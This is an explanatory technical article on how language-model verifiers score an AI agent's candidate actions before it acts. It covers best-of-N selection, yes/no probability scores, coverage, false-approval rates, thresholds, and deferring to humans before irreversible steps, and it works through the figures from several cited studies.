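# Using a language model to score candidate actions before an agent acts: how reliable are the scores?

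## What it means to score actions before choosing one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task step by step on a phone, in a web browser, through a robot or with software tools. An agent usually generates one next action and performs it immediately. Alternatively, it can gather several possible next actions, have a language model score each one, and perform the one with the highest score.

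Suppose a user wants a phone agent to share a file. The file's name is on the screen, and the agent can tap it, press and hold it, or go back to the previous screen. A second model receives three prompts, one for each action. Each prompt contains the user's request, a record of the agent's actions so far, a description of the screen and the proposed action, followed by the question of whether that action helps to complete the task. A good scoring model would rate pressing and holding the name, which brings up the share button, above tapping it, which only opens the file for reading. *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that works this way and that failed at this step by tapping the file.

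Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. The phone, with its apps and files, is the agent's environment. The policy is the model that proposes the next action. Formally, it assigns a probability to every possible action, given the task and the history, which is the record of everything the agent has seen and done. A candidate action is a possible next action that the agent considers before acting. The verifier is the model that judges whether a candidate is right, given the task and the history, and its yes or no answer is the verdict.

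The verifier may approve more than one candidate, so its verdicts often can't settle the choice, and the candidates have to be ranked by a numerical score. The score can be the probability that the verifier assigned to the word "yes" or, if the verifier judges the same candidate several times, the share of its verdicts that were yes. Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

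Best-of-N can also apply to whole runs. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) defines it over trajectories, which are the full sequences of observations and actions from the instruction to the end. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) applies it at every step of a simulated household robot's work. An agent has to finish a run before the whole run can be judged. That is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm on a real phone, where five runs might share the same file five times. Judging one action is called step-level judging, and a model trained to do it is a process reward model. Judging a whole run is called trajectory-level judging, and a model that scores finished runs is an outcome reward model.

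Verifiers also differ in whether they have been trained for the job. An off-the-shelf verifier is a general pre-trained model that only gets the question in a prompt. A fine-tuned verifier is such a model trained further on examples of right and wrong actions.

### Why checking looked easier than choosing

Solving a Sudoku takes far longer than checking the solution. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses this example, along with a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but almost anyone can quickly try out.

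Researchers call the same asymmetry in language models the generation-verification gap, meaning that a model judges outputs more accurately than it produces them. For example, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, *The Future of Facts*, 2026). Part of the reason is plausibly that a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas the model draws an answer one word at a time from its whole vocabulary and can go wrong at each draw. *Mind the Gap* (2024) examines how far a model can improve itself by checking its own outputs and training on the ones that pass.

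The idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one has older roots in computer science. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. A computer can check a proposed route quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for finding one in every network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result for language models whose own output probabilities serve as the score. Such a model can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce right ones. Its chance of producing a right answer may grow by no more than a constant factor during that training.

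For agents, the argument is that a policy must generate the right action from among everything it could write, while a verifier only has to identify which actions on a list would help. Dai and colleagues give this as a reason for their design.

It is reasonable to expect a model to check answers better than it generates them, but it can still check badly, because this gap only compares the model with itself. The gap also doesn't hold for every task. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. How well a model checks also depends on the wrong answers it is given. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London". An agent's wrong candidates will often be plausible, like London, since an action such as tapping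 a file is a sensible thing to do with a file even when it is the wrong choice.

How common the wrong answers are counts as well. Davidson and colleagues write α for the share of wrong answers among those that the model has to check, and they measure verification as

(1 − α) × P(yes, given a right answer) + α × P(no, given a wrong answer) − max(α, 1 − α).

The last term removes the credit a model would get for always giving the more common verdict. Suppose nine in ten candidate actions on a phone screen are wrong. A verifier that answers "no" to all of them is right nine times in ten, but its verdicts don't help the agent choose among them.

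### Where the method came from

The basic method for language models comes from work on school math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. Given a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. They justified the method partly by arguing that verifying a solution is generally simpler than generating one. Marking by the final answer took little effort, but they acknowledged that it counted some solutions as right even though they reached the right number by bad reasoning.

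The following year, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used language model scores to choose a robot's actions. The paper started from the problem that language models do not observe the effects of their words, so a model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner in a room that has none. Its system, SayCan, gave a robot a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge, and computed two numbers for each. The first was the probability that the language model assigned to the skill's description as the next step in following the instruction, rather than a yes-or-no answer. The second, called the affordance, was a separate model's learned estimate of the chance that the robot could complete the skill from its current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, the robot performed the skill with the largest product, and the process repeated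 until the highest-scoring option was "done".

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability of "true", which they named P(True), is a score that requires no further training. They noted that a model might find it hard to judge its own answers. Those answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, where an answer from someone else would be easier to classify, or the model may be overconfident about its own work. The same worry applies to an agent whose policy and verifier are the same model or closely related models.

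In 2024, most trained verifiers output only a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, published that year, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" in ordinary text and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the verdict is text, the verifier can write out its reasoning first. One of their examples is a word problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each, with a solution that charges for only one. The solution reads smoothly, but the verifier finds the error when it redoes the calculation and accounts for the word "each". The verifier can also reason through the same solution several times, and the score is then the average probability of "Yes". V-Droid and the household system of Singhi and colleagues apply this format to actions.

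### What changes when the verifier judges an action

An agent's verifier rarely has all the information it needs, whereas a verifier checking school mathematics normally needs only the problem and the proposed solution. A household robot receives a camera image of whatever is in front of it, and a phone agent receives one screen of one app. Xi and colleagues treat such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model in which actions change an underlying state that the agent knows only through observations. In an example from Singhi and colleagues, a robot has to fetch a tennis racket that lies somewhere between the beds. "Pick up the racket" is the wrong action until the robot has found the racket, and the verifier has to determine from the history and a single image whether it has.

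A verifier also has to judge an action before the action takes effect. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for phone agents, gives two examples from the file-storage app Dropbox. Tapping "Delete link" only opens a confirmation dialog, but tapping "Share" once there is a recipient shares the file immediately. A verifier that expects another confirmation screen can therefore let the "Share" tap through. For this reason, *MobileGrail* does not penalise a check for stopping an unauthorised deletion at the first tap, even if a dialog would have followed.

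Some designs make the prediction explicit. The prompt in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tells the verifier to predict how the action will change the screen before judging it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes two judges. One is given the current screen and the proposed action, and the other compares screenshots from before and after the action. The second judge has better evidence, but it can only assess an action that has already been taken.

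Even a verifier that predicted every effect would not always find one right action. An agent can often reach the same settings page through a menu or a search box. A poor click may also do almost no harm, since Xi and colleagues observe that a web agent that lands on the wrong page can press the back button. They conclude that actions are not clearly right or wrong in the way that steps in a mathematical argument are, and they base their scores on a quantity from reinforcement learning, Q(s, a), which is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and the policy chooses every action after that. Where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q(s, a) equals the probability of finishing the task. Under this definition, several candidates can be equally good. An action's value also depends on the policy that follows it, so a shortcut through an unfamiliar menu may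 be good for a capable policy and bad for one that tends to get lost.

A useful action can also look like a detour. In another example from Xi and colleagues, an agent tasked with posting a comment may first have to leave the page and log in. A verifier that rewarded closeness to the comment box would reject this necessary step. Other steps only provide information, for example that something does not work. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the steps of tool-using agents with three values: +1 for a correct step that advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 for a wrong or harmful one. If an agent opens a valid web address and the server returns an error, the step gets a 0. A yes-or-no verdict has no middle value, so how these steps are judged depends on the wording of the question. A verifier asked whether a step is "helpful for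 completing the task" may reject opening an unfamiliar menu, even though that may be the best action.

Some mistakes, however, cannot be undone. Fan and colleagues contrast mathematics, where a solver can often return to an earlier line and repair it, with tools that send emails and delete files. *Coati* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a phone agent was about to submit an order form with the number of copies left at two, although the task called for three. A check before the final tap caught the wrong number, and the agent corrected it. Without that check, the system could have discovered the error only after placing the order. *OS-Oracle* (2025) uses a verifier for the same purpose but does not rank candidate actions. The agent proposes one action, and if the verifier rejects it, the agent tries again, up to three times.

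The harm from wrongly approving an action depends on whether the agent can undo it. If it can, as with a back button, a wrong approval wastes a little time, and a verifier that rejects every uncertain action may do more harm by keeping the agent from exploring. If it can't, as with a deleted file, one wrong approval can ruin the task or cause damage outside it. An off-the-shelf model will answer yes or no about any action in its prompt, and its yes looks the same whether or not the action can be undone. This raises the question of when a general model's answer should decide the action.

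## Collecting candidates and turning a verdict into a score

A verifier can only evaluate the actions that the agent submits, so the agent first collects candidates. It then writes a prompt for each one, converts the verifier's answers into scores, and either performs the action with the highest score or declines to choose.

### Listing every action or sampling a few

On a phone, an agent can list nearly everything it could do next. V-Droid builds its list from the text description of the screen that Android's accessibility service provides. Fixed rules pick out each element that a user could click, press and hold, scroll or edit, and pair it with the matching action. V-Droid then adds six default actions that may have no button on the screen: open an app, wait, go to the home screen, go back, answer the user's question, and declare the task complete. Its verifier scored an average of 50.3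 actions per step, according to Dai and colleagues. Because declaring the task complete is one of the candidates, the verifier's scores also determine when the agent stops. If that action wrongly gets the highest score, the run ends with the task unfinished.

The list can still have gaps. Dai and colleagues trace some of V-Droid's failures to inaccurate information from the accessibility service, which left useful actions off the list. Typed text is a bigger gap, because nobody can list everything a user might write in a box. V-Droid lists only typing into a particular box as an action, and a language model writes the text after the verifier has chosen that action. The model also fills in the name of the app to open and the answer to the user's question after the verifier's choice. In a sample of 2,000 real tasks, 12.4% of actions needed completing this way, rising to 25.5% in calendar tasks.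 The verifier never scores this content, so the agent can enter the wrong date even when the verifier has correctly chosen the date field.

The alternative is to sample candidates from the policy. VeGAS, the household system of Singhi and colleagues, samples 16 at every step, each with reasoning that leads up to the action. It uses a temperature of 0.7 so that the policy's output varies between samples. Sampling also works when the possible actions can't be listed. For example, *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) samples eight commands at a time for an agent that works in a computer terminal.

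Many of the samples will be duplicates, sometimes in different words. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group equivalent actions, such as answering "N/A" or "Not found". Grouping reduces the number of verifier calls, and the size of each group shows how strongly the policy favours that action.

A sampled set may not contain the right action. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate in the set is right, and it limits what even a perfect verifier could achieve. Singhi and colleagues measured it on LangR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks whose instructions differ from the training instructions in wording or structure. Coverage was 0.681 with two candidates, 0.794 with four and 0.894 with ten.

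These figures rise more slowly than they would if the policy had the same chance of proposing a right action at every step. In that case, coverage of 0.681 with two draws would imply a chance of about 0.44 per draw, and coverage would reach 0.90 with four draws and more than 0.99 with ten. The slower rise suggests that many steps are easy for the policy, while at others it almost never proposes a right action, so drawing more candidates helps little there.

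Singhi and colleagues based these coverage figures on the judgments of o3, an OpenAI model, because LangR has no record of which individual actions are right. If o3 accepted a wrong action, that action would count towards coverage, and o3 has more chances to make that mistake with ten candidates than with two. The true figure for ten candidates could well be lower than 0.894, although o3 may also have rejected some right actions.

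Kang and colleagues had no labels for single actions either, and they tested coverage indirectly. They kept a small policy fixed and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, choose among the small policy's commands. Success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 50.0% without selection to 64.6% with four candidates and 68.0% with eight. The stronger model could only select, so the better commands must have been among the small policy's samples. Task completion is firmer evidence than a judge's opinion of each action, but it doesn't give a figure for coverage, because the stronger model may have overlooked good commands too.

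An agent can also include an explicit option for actions missing from its list. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model write four possible next steps for a robot, then added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model can then put its probability on the fifth option when the other four are all poor.

### What the prompt contains

V-Droid's prompt contains the goal, the history, the screen, guidelines for operating a phone and an instruction to answer strictly "Yes" or "No". The candidate action appears only in the question at the end, so the text before that question is the same for all candidates, which saves computation.

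What counts as a yes depends on the question the model is asked. In VeGAS, an action is correct if it advances the task, even when the policy chose it for a bad reason. In one training example, a robot should move a cleanser but plans to move a bowl. Its first action, going to the kitchen counter, gets a yes because the cleanser could also be there, but picking up the bowl gets a no. A yes under this standard approves only the next action, and the plan behind it may still be wrong.

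V-Droid's success rate depended heavily on how its action history was written. Dai and colleagues compared three forms on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. V-Droid completed 59.5% of the tasks when GPT-4 wrote a summary after each action. It completed 46.1% when fixed rules produced the summaries, for example by noting that the agent clicked "Save" and that an "OK" box then appeared. With only a list of past actions, it completed 40.0%, and the agent repeated actions because the list didn't show what they had achieved.

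The verifier may not account for all of that drop, because the model that fills in typed text relies on the same history. Dai and colleagues also changed the history only at test time, so some of the drop may come from a mismatch with the verifier's training. Even so, a builder who skips the summaries to save the three seconds GPT-4 takes to write each one should expect more failed tasks.

Images mattered much less in VeGAS. Its verifier normally receives the instruction, the past actions, the current camera image, and the candidate together with the policy's reasoning. When Singhi and colleagues trained another verifier without the image, average success stayed at 71% on LangR and fell from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED, a second household benchmark. They point out that the text-only verifier still gets some visual information, because the policy's reasoning describes the scene in words. They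 also suspect that these benchmarks contain few cases where an object is partly hidden or a small visual detail is decisive.

If the policy wrongly writes that a plum is within reach, a text-only verifier has little to check the statement against. The result therefore applies to policies that describe their surroundings accurately, and it wouldn't justify removing the screenshot from a verifier for an agent that often misreads the screen.

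Kang and colleagues give their verifier the task, the history and the commands, but not the policy's reasoning for each command. That reasoning can explain an action that looks odd by itself, such as a detour to a login page, but it can also make a wrong action sound sensible. Neither paper directly compares scoring with and without the reasoning.

### From a verdict to a number

The simplest score is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes" as the first word of its answer:

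s(a) = P("yes" | goal, history, current state, candidate a, question)

An untrained verifier can supply this number directly. The finished V-Droid also works from the first word alone, without written reasoning, but an added network layer converts the word probabilities into the score. Its scores are therefore useful for ranking but aren't probabilities.

Scoring the single word "yes" also avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, since the word is the same length for every candidate. Ren and colleagues found that the probability of a full action description is a poor score because it depends heavily on the description's length.

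The probabilities of "yes" can be too close together to rank candidates. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the memory of long-running agents, reports that p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) tends to be very close to 1. In a sample that the paper checked on one model, Gemma, the rejected word had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The paper therefore uses the log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), which give the same ranking but spread out the scores near 1. Suppose "no" has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for one candidate and 10⁻⁸ for another. Both scores round to 1.000, but the log-odds are about 23.0 and 18.4.

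Log-odds make small differences visible, including meaningless ones. When the same paper scored identical prompts twice, the log-odds on one type of model typically moved by 0.2 to 0.5. An agent that uses such a model should treat smaller gaps as ties. Very high log-odds show only that the model is nearly certain, and it can still be wrong.

The other common score is the share of yes verdicts. The verifier reasons about the same candidate M times and gives a verdict each time. With v = 1 for a yes and v = 0 for a no, the score is

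s(a) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M.

VeGAS uses M = 5. This score doesn't require word probabilities, which Lee and colleagues note are not available for every model accessed through a provider's API. Averaging also reduces the effect of one bad line of reasoning.

With only five verdicts, however, the score can take just six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so 16 candidates can't all have different scores. Chance also has a large effect on the scores. If the verifier would approve a good candidate 80% of the time and a worse one 60% of the time, then with five verdicts each, the two tie in about 21% of cases and the worse one scores higher in about 14%.

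The averaged probability of "yes" that Zhang and colleagues use, by default over 32 passages of reasoning, differs in that a hesitant yes counts for less than a firm one. (Some verifiers give a rating on a scale instead of a yes or no, and the agent can average over that scale.)

The file-sharing task from the introduction shows how these scores can differ. The numbers are invented, and the verdict is yes whenever the probability of "yes" is above one half.

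| Candidate | Probability of "yes" without reasoning | Probability of "yes" after each of five passages of reasoning | Share of yes verdicts | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and hold the file name | 0.74 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.92, 0.88 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tap the file name | 0.71 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.75, 0.30, 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Go back | 0.12 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

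Without reasoning, pressing and holding wins by 0.03, which is too little to rely on. The right and wrong actions tie on the share of yes verdicts. The mean probability breaks the tie because each yes verdict for tapping had only a moderate probability.

### Choosing an action, or declining to

VeGAS performs the action with the highest average score, and its published procedure has no separate rule for ties. Code that searches for a maximum usually returns the first of the tied candidates, so the robot's action would depend on their order in the list. A builder can do better by collecting more verdicts on only the tied candidates, or by choosing the one the policy proposed most often.

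The choice among candidates should give some weight to how often the policy sampled each action. When Lee and colleagues had a model choose among a web agent's sampled actions, it sometimes rejected an action on which nearly all the samples agreed. Runs where this happened at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, against 46.9% for the others. When they called the model only if the samples disagreed, success on one web benchmark was 47.9%, compared with 42.4% for taking the most frequent action and 42.8% for calling the model at every step. The 47.9% comes from the best of several thresholds, and the average over all of them was 45.6%.

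Disagreement can also show up in the verifier's scores. Dai and colleagues measured it by entropy while they collected training data for V-Droid:

E = −Σ s(a) log s(a), summed over all candidates.

Entropy is low when one candidate has nearly all of the total score and high when several share it. For this to work, the scores have to add up to 1. Otherwise, three candidates tied at a raw score of 0.99 would give an entropy close to zero, as if one were the clear choice.

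When the entropy was high, a human annotator reviewed and corrected the surrounding steps. To test the signal, Dai and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so half the steps counted as confident and half as doubtful. The table gives shares of all steps.

| Round of training | Confident and right | Confident but wrong | Doubtful and wrong | Doubtful but right | Accuracy of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
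| Second (27,000 pairs of actions) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Third (55,000 pairs) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (110,000 pairs) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Entropy was useless in the second round, when confident steps were right 22% of the time and doubtful ones 20%. The figures were 84% and 32% in the third round, and 80% and 38% in the fourth, so a fifth of confident steps were still wrong. Entropy therefore became informative only after training had made the scores informative, and these results give no reason to trust it with an off-the-shelf verifier.

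Entropy also can't detect a step where every candidate is bad. Scores of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same entropy as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 once each set is scaled to add up to 1. An agent therefore needs to check that the highest score is above a minimum, as well as how close the other scores are to it.

Ren and colleagues set such a minimum from data. They collected 400 example situations in which they knew the right option and looked at the score the language model gave it. They then chose a minimum that the right option would pass in the desired share of situations, such as 85%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores above the minimum. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and two bowls are on the counter, both options should pass, and the robot asks which one.

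The method comes with a statistical guarantee that the robot will complete at least the desired share of tasks, assuming that new situations resemble the examples and that the person always answers correctly. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, because a robot with uninformative scores can meet its target by asking the person for help all the time. It therefore covers the robot and the person together, and the fewer questions the robot needs to ask, the more the scores contribute.

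A threshold also has to fit the verifier. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses two thresholds. The system accepts a response that scores above the upper one, rejects a response that scores below the lower one, and refers anything in between to a more reliable judge. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, since a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different models. The system also refers a small random share of the clear cases to the judge, because wrong answers that score above the upper threshold would otherwise go undetected.

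When no candidate passes, the agent can sample again. This is worth trying if the policy sometimes proposes the right action, but the coverage figures suggest that at the hardest steps it may keep proposing wrong ones. An agent that lists every action instead of sampling gains nothing from listing them again, so it has to look for actions it missed or get help.

Help from a stronger model can improve an agent's success. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a small model act by default and passed a step to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty about its action was high. Passing on about 15% of decisions matched the larger model's success on text-based household tasks. In one pairing, success rose from 68% to 81%. But passing on steps at random raised it to 77%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model at all, and less from choosing when to use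 it.

An agent that asks for help needs a helper that is better than it is at the steps it asks about. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to state its confidence with each action and to ask for help when its confidence was low. On 50 instructions tested on real phones, the agent completed 70% with a person's help but only 32% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o completed 36% by itself.

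*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that asking for help is most valuable just before an action the agent can't undo, because afterward even a perfect helper may be unable to complete the task. A single score threshold for all actions is therefore hard to justify, and an agent should need a much higher score, or a person's approval, for an action it can't undo. The paper also distinguishes handing over the decision from asking for missing information, such as which of two files to share, after which the agent continues alone.

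## How accurate the verifier must be

A verifier can reject a right action or approve a wrong one, and how much each kind of mistake matters depends on how many of the candidates are right. A verifier that works well on a few sampled actions can therefore fail on a list of 50.

### From error rates to the chosen action

Suppose an agent samples its candidates from the policy, and each candidate is right with probability p. The verifier says yes to a right action with probability s and to a wrong one with probability f, its false-yes rate. (Here s is a rate, not the score s(a).) A candidate is then both right and approved with probability ps, and both wrong and approved with probability (1 − p)f. If the agent picks one of the approved candidates at random, that action is right with probability

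ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of candidates, N, doesn't appear in the formula because a larger sample contains more approved mistakes as well as more approved correct actions. The table shows the result for p = 0.4 and s = 0.9.

| False-yes rate f | Calculation | Chance that the chosen action is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36) | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) | 0.75 |

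All three verifiers recognise nine in ten right actions, but the one with f = 0.9 also approves nine in ten wrong ones, so the agent does no better than if it picked a candidate at random. Since general models tend to approve what an agent proposes, a builder should measure f before anything else.

The formula only applies when at least one candidate gets a yes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) multiplies it by the chance that this happens, 1 − (1 − q)^N, and counts a step with no yes as a failure. Here q = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that a given candidate gets a yes. With f = 0.2, q is 0.48, and checking a single candidate gives a success rate of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for performing it unchecked. Four candidates give 0.70 and sixteen give 0.75, where the rate levels off even though coverage has passed 0.99. Iyengar also found that checking a single candidate lowered the success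 rate in data from a coding agent. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 32.5% of tasks, but only 25.1% when the system discarded attempts that scored below 0.5.

The formula also gives the false-yes rate needed to reach a target accuracy. For the chosen action to be right nine times in ten, with p = 0.4 and s = 0.9, f has to be below about 0.07. A stricter verifier can help, even if it rejects many right actions. With the same p, s = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the chosen action is right 87% of the time, provided the agent can keep sampling until an action passes.

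All of this assumes that the candidates at a step are drawn independently and that the verifier errs independently on each. In practice, a policy often samples the same wrong action several times, and a verifier that approves it once will probably approve the copies. Checking with other models may not help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were judged correct by at least six of eight models.

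Putting averages into the formula is also a mistake. Suppose p is 0.8 at half of the steps and 0 at the other half. The average is still 0.4, for which the formula gives 75% with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. But the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time at the easy steps and never at the hard ones, or 47% overall. The coverage figures for VeGAS suggested such a split between easy and hard steps. Iyengar also found one in a math benchmark, where a small Llama model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

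### When the agent lists every action

When an agent lists everything it could do, nearly all the candidates are wrong. Suppose exactly one of 50 candidates is right, and the verifier approves the right action with probability s = 0.9 and each wrong action with probability f = 0.05. Its accuracy per candidate is (0.9 + 49 × 0.95) / 50, or about 95%. But it also approves 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 wrong actions on average, so when it approves the right action, it usually approves at least one wrong action too.

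If the verifier approves the right action and K wrong ones, a random choice among them finds the right one with probability 1/(1 + K). Averaging over K, and including the 0.9 chance that the right action gets a yes at all, gives

0.9 × (1 − 0.95^50) / (50 × 0.05) = 0.9 × 0.923 / 2.5 ≈ 0.33.

The agent picks the right action a third of the time. To choose correctly nine times in ten, even a verifier that always approved the right action would have to approve no more than about 0.4% of wrong actions.

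A graded score avoids this loss if it ranks the right action first, because the agent can then choose the highest-scoring action among those that would all get a yes. The right action could even score 0.45, a no if yes starts at 0.5, and the agent would still choose it as long as the other 49 scored lower. This is why a system like V-Droid can work while scoring about 50 actions per step.

Evidence is mixed on whether real scores rank candidates well enough to justify picking the highest-scoring one. On the coding agent's attempts, Iyengar found that picking the highest score beat every yes-or-no threshold tested whenever there were at least two attempts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the answer that a combination of verifiers scored highest was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using yes-or-no verdicts from a single judge call.

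Finer scores also can't supply knowledge that the verifier lacks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of finished runs by agents working in a computer terminal. Whole-number scores tied in 27% of comparisons. They replaced the single most likely score with an average of up to 20 score levels, weighted by their probabilities. The verifier then ranked the successful run above the failed one in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore misjudgments rather than ties.

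### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

The policy occasionally proposes a mistake that the verifier scores above every correct action, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring action will then make that mistake. A larger sample of candidates is more likely to contain such a mistake.

Suppose 40% of candidates are right, 5% are overrated mistakes that outscore every right action, and 55% are mistakes that score below every right action. An agent that samples N candidates independently and takes the highest-scoring one chooses correctly if the sample contains at least one right action and no overrated mistake. The probability of this is 0.95^N − 0.55^N.

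| Candidates N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing correctly | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

This verifier scores a right action above a wrong one 92% of the time, but with 32 candidates, the agent still does much worse than it would by picking one at random.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for independent candidates that are simply right or wrong, adding more can lower the success rate only if a higher score somewhere on the scale means a lower chance of being right. They also prove that results with a few candidates can't predict results with many, because results with many depend only on the verifier's accuracy at the very top of the scale. On one school math question, several verifiers gave almost the same success rate with up to three candidates and clearly different rates with more. A builder who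 plans to use 16 candidates should therefore test with 16.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, saw a similar reversal when trained verifiers chose which partial solutions to continue. On competition problems, one type of verifier helped when the system produced a single solution, but it fell behind plain repeated sampling at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. In 77–89% of the failed searches with that type, the system had found at least one partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but at some step the verifier discarded every such solution. The comparison favours plain sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the final solutions is right, without requiring the system to choose among them.

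*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more candidates it takes before the verifier accepts one, the more likely the accepted candidate is to be wrong. If the policy never proposes a correct action at some step, and the verifier accepts wrong actions at a rate f of 0.05, about one candidate in 20 will still pass.

### From one step to a whole task

An agent that is right at 95% of steps and cannot repair a mistake completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20 = 0.36. A verifier that raised its accuracy to 98% per step would nearly double that probability, to 0.98^20 = 0.67. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the task length at which an agent has an even chance of success as about ln 0.5 / ln r steps, where r is the success rate per step. That is about 14 steps at 95% and 34 at 98%.

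This calculation assumes that the success rate stays constant and that every error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning, in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The reasoning models resisted the effect of the inserted mistakes. An agent's history also contains its earlier mistakes, and both the policy and the verifier read that history.

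A step that counts as wrong doesn't always ruin the task. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move a camera to a target viewpoint. The model matched the reference action at 72.1% of single steps but succeeded in only 9.4% of full episodes, which took roughly 30 decisions. The paper attributes the gap to compounding errors and to training that never taught the model to recover from them. But if every mismatch ruined the episode, the success rate would be about 0.721^30, or less than one in 10,000, so most mismatches can't have done so. Many were probably acceptable alternatives to the reference action.

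### What each measure hides

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. On the list of 50 actions, a verifier that rejects every action is 98% accurate, even though it never finds the right one. That is higher than the 95% accuracy of the verifier that finds the right action a third of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on right and wrong actions, (s + 1 − f) / 2, so a verifier that always says no scores 50%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for yes-or-no checks of agents' work, and the best model reached 89.4% on coding runs. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes. A verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.11 and another with s = 0.8 and f = 0.01 both have a balanced accuracy of 89.5%. On the list of 50, with random tie-breaking, the first finds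 the right action 16% of the time and the second 63%.

Pairwise accuracy is the chance that a right action scores higher than a wrong one, with a tie counted as half. It compares the right action with only one wrong action at a time. If there are 49 wrong actions and each independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the right one, the right action beats them all only 0.99^49 = 61% of the time.

A pairwise figure can also mislead if the right and wrong actions in a pair come from different steps. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. AUROC is often computed with pairs drawn from different steps. A verifier can then get a high AUROC by giving high scores to every action at easy steps, which doesn't help an agent choose between actions at the same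 step.

The same problem affects correlations between scores and human labels. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole set but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring reply achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. When Landesberg added deliberately bad replies to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge had not changed.

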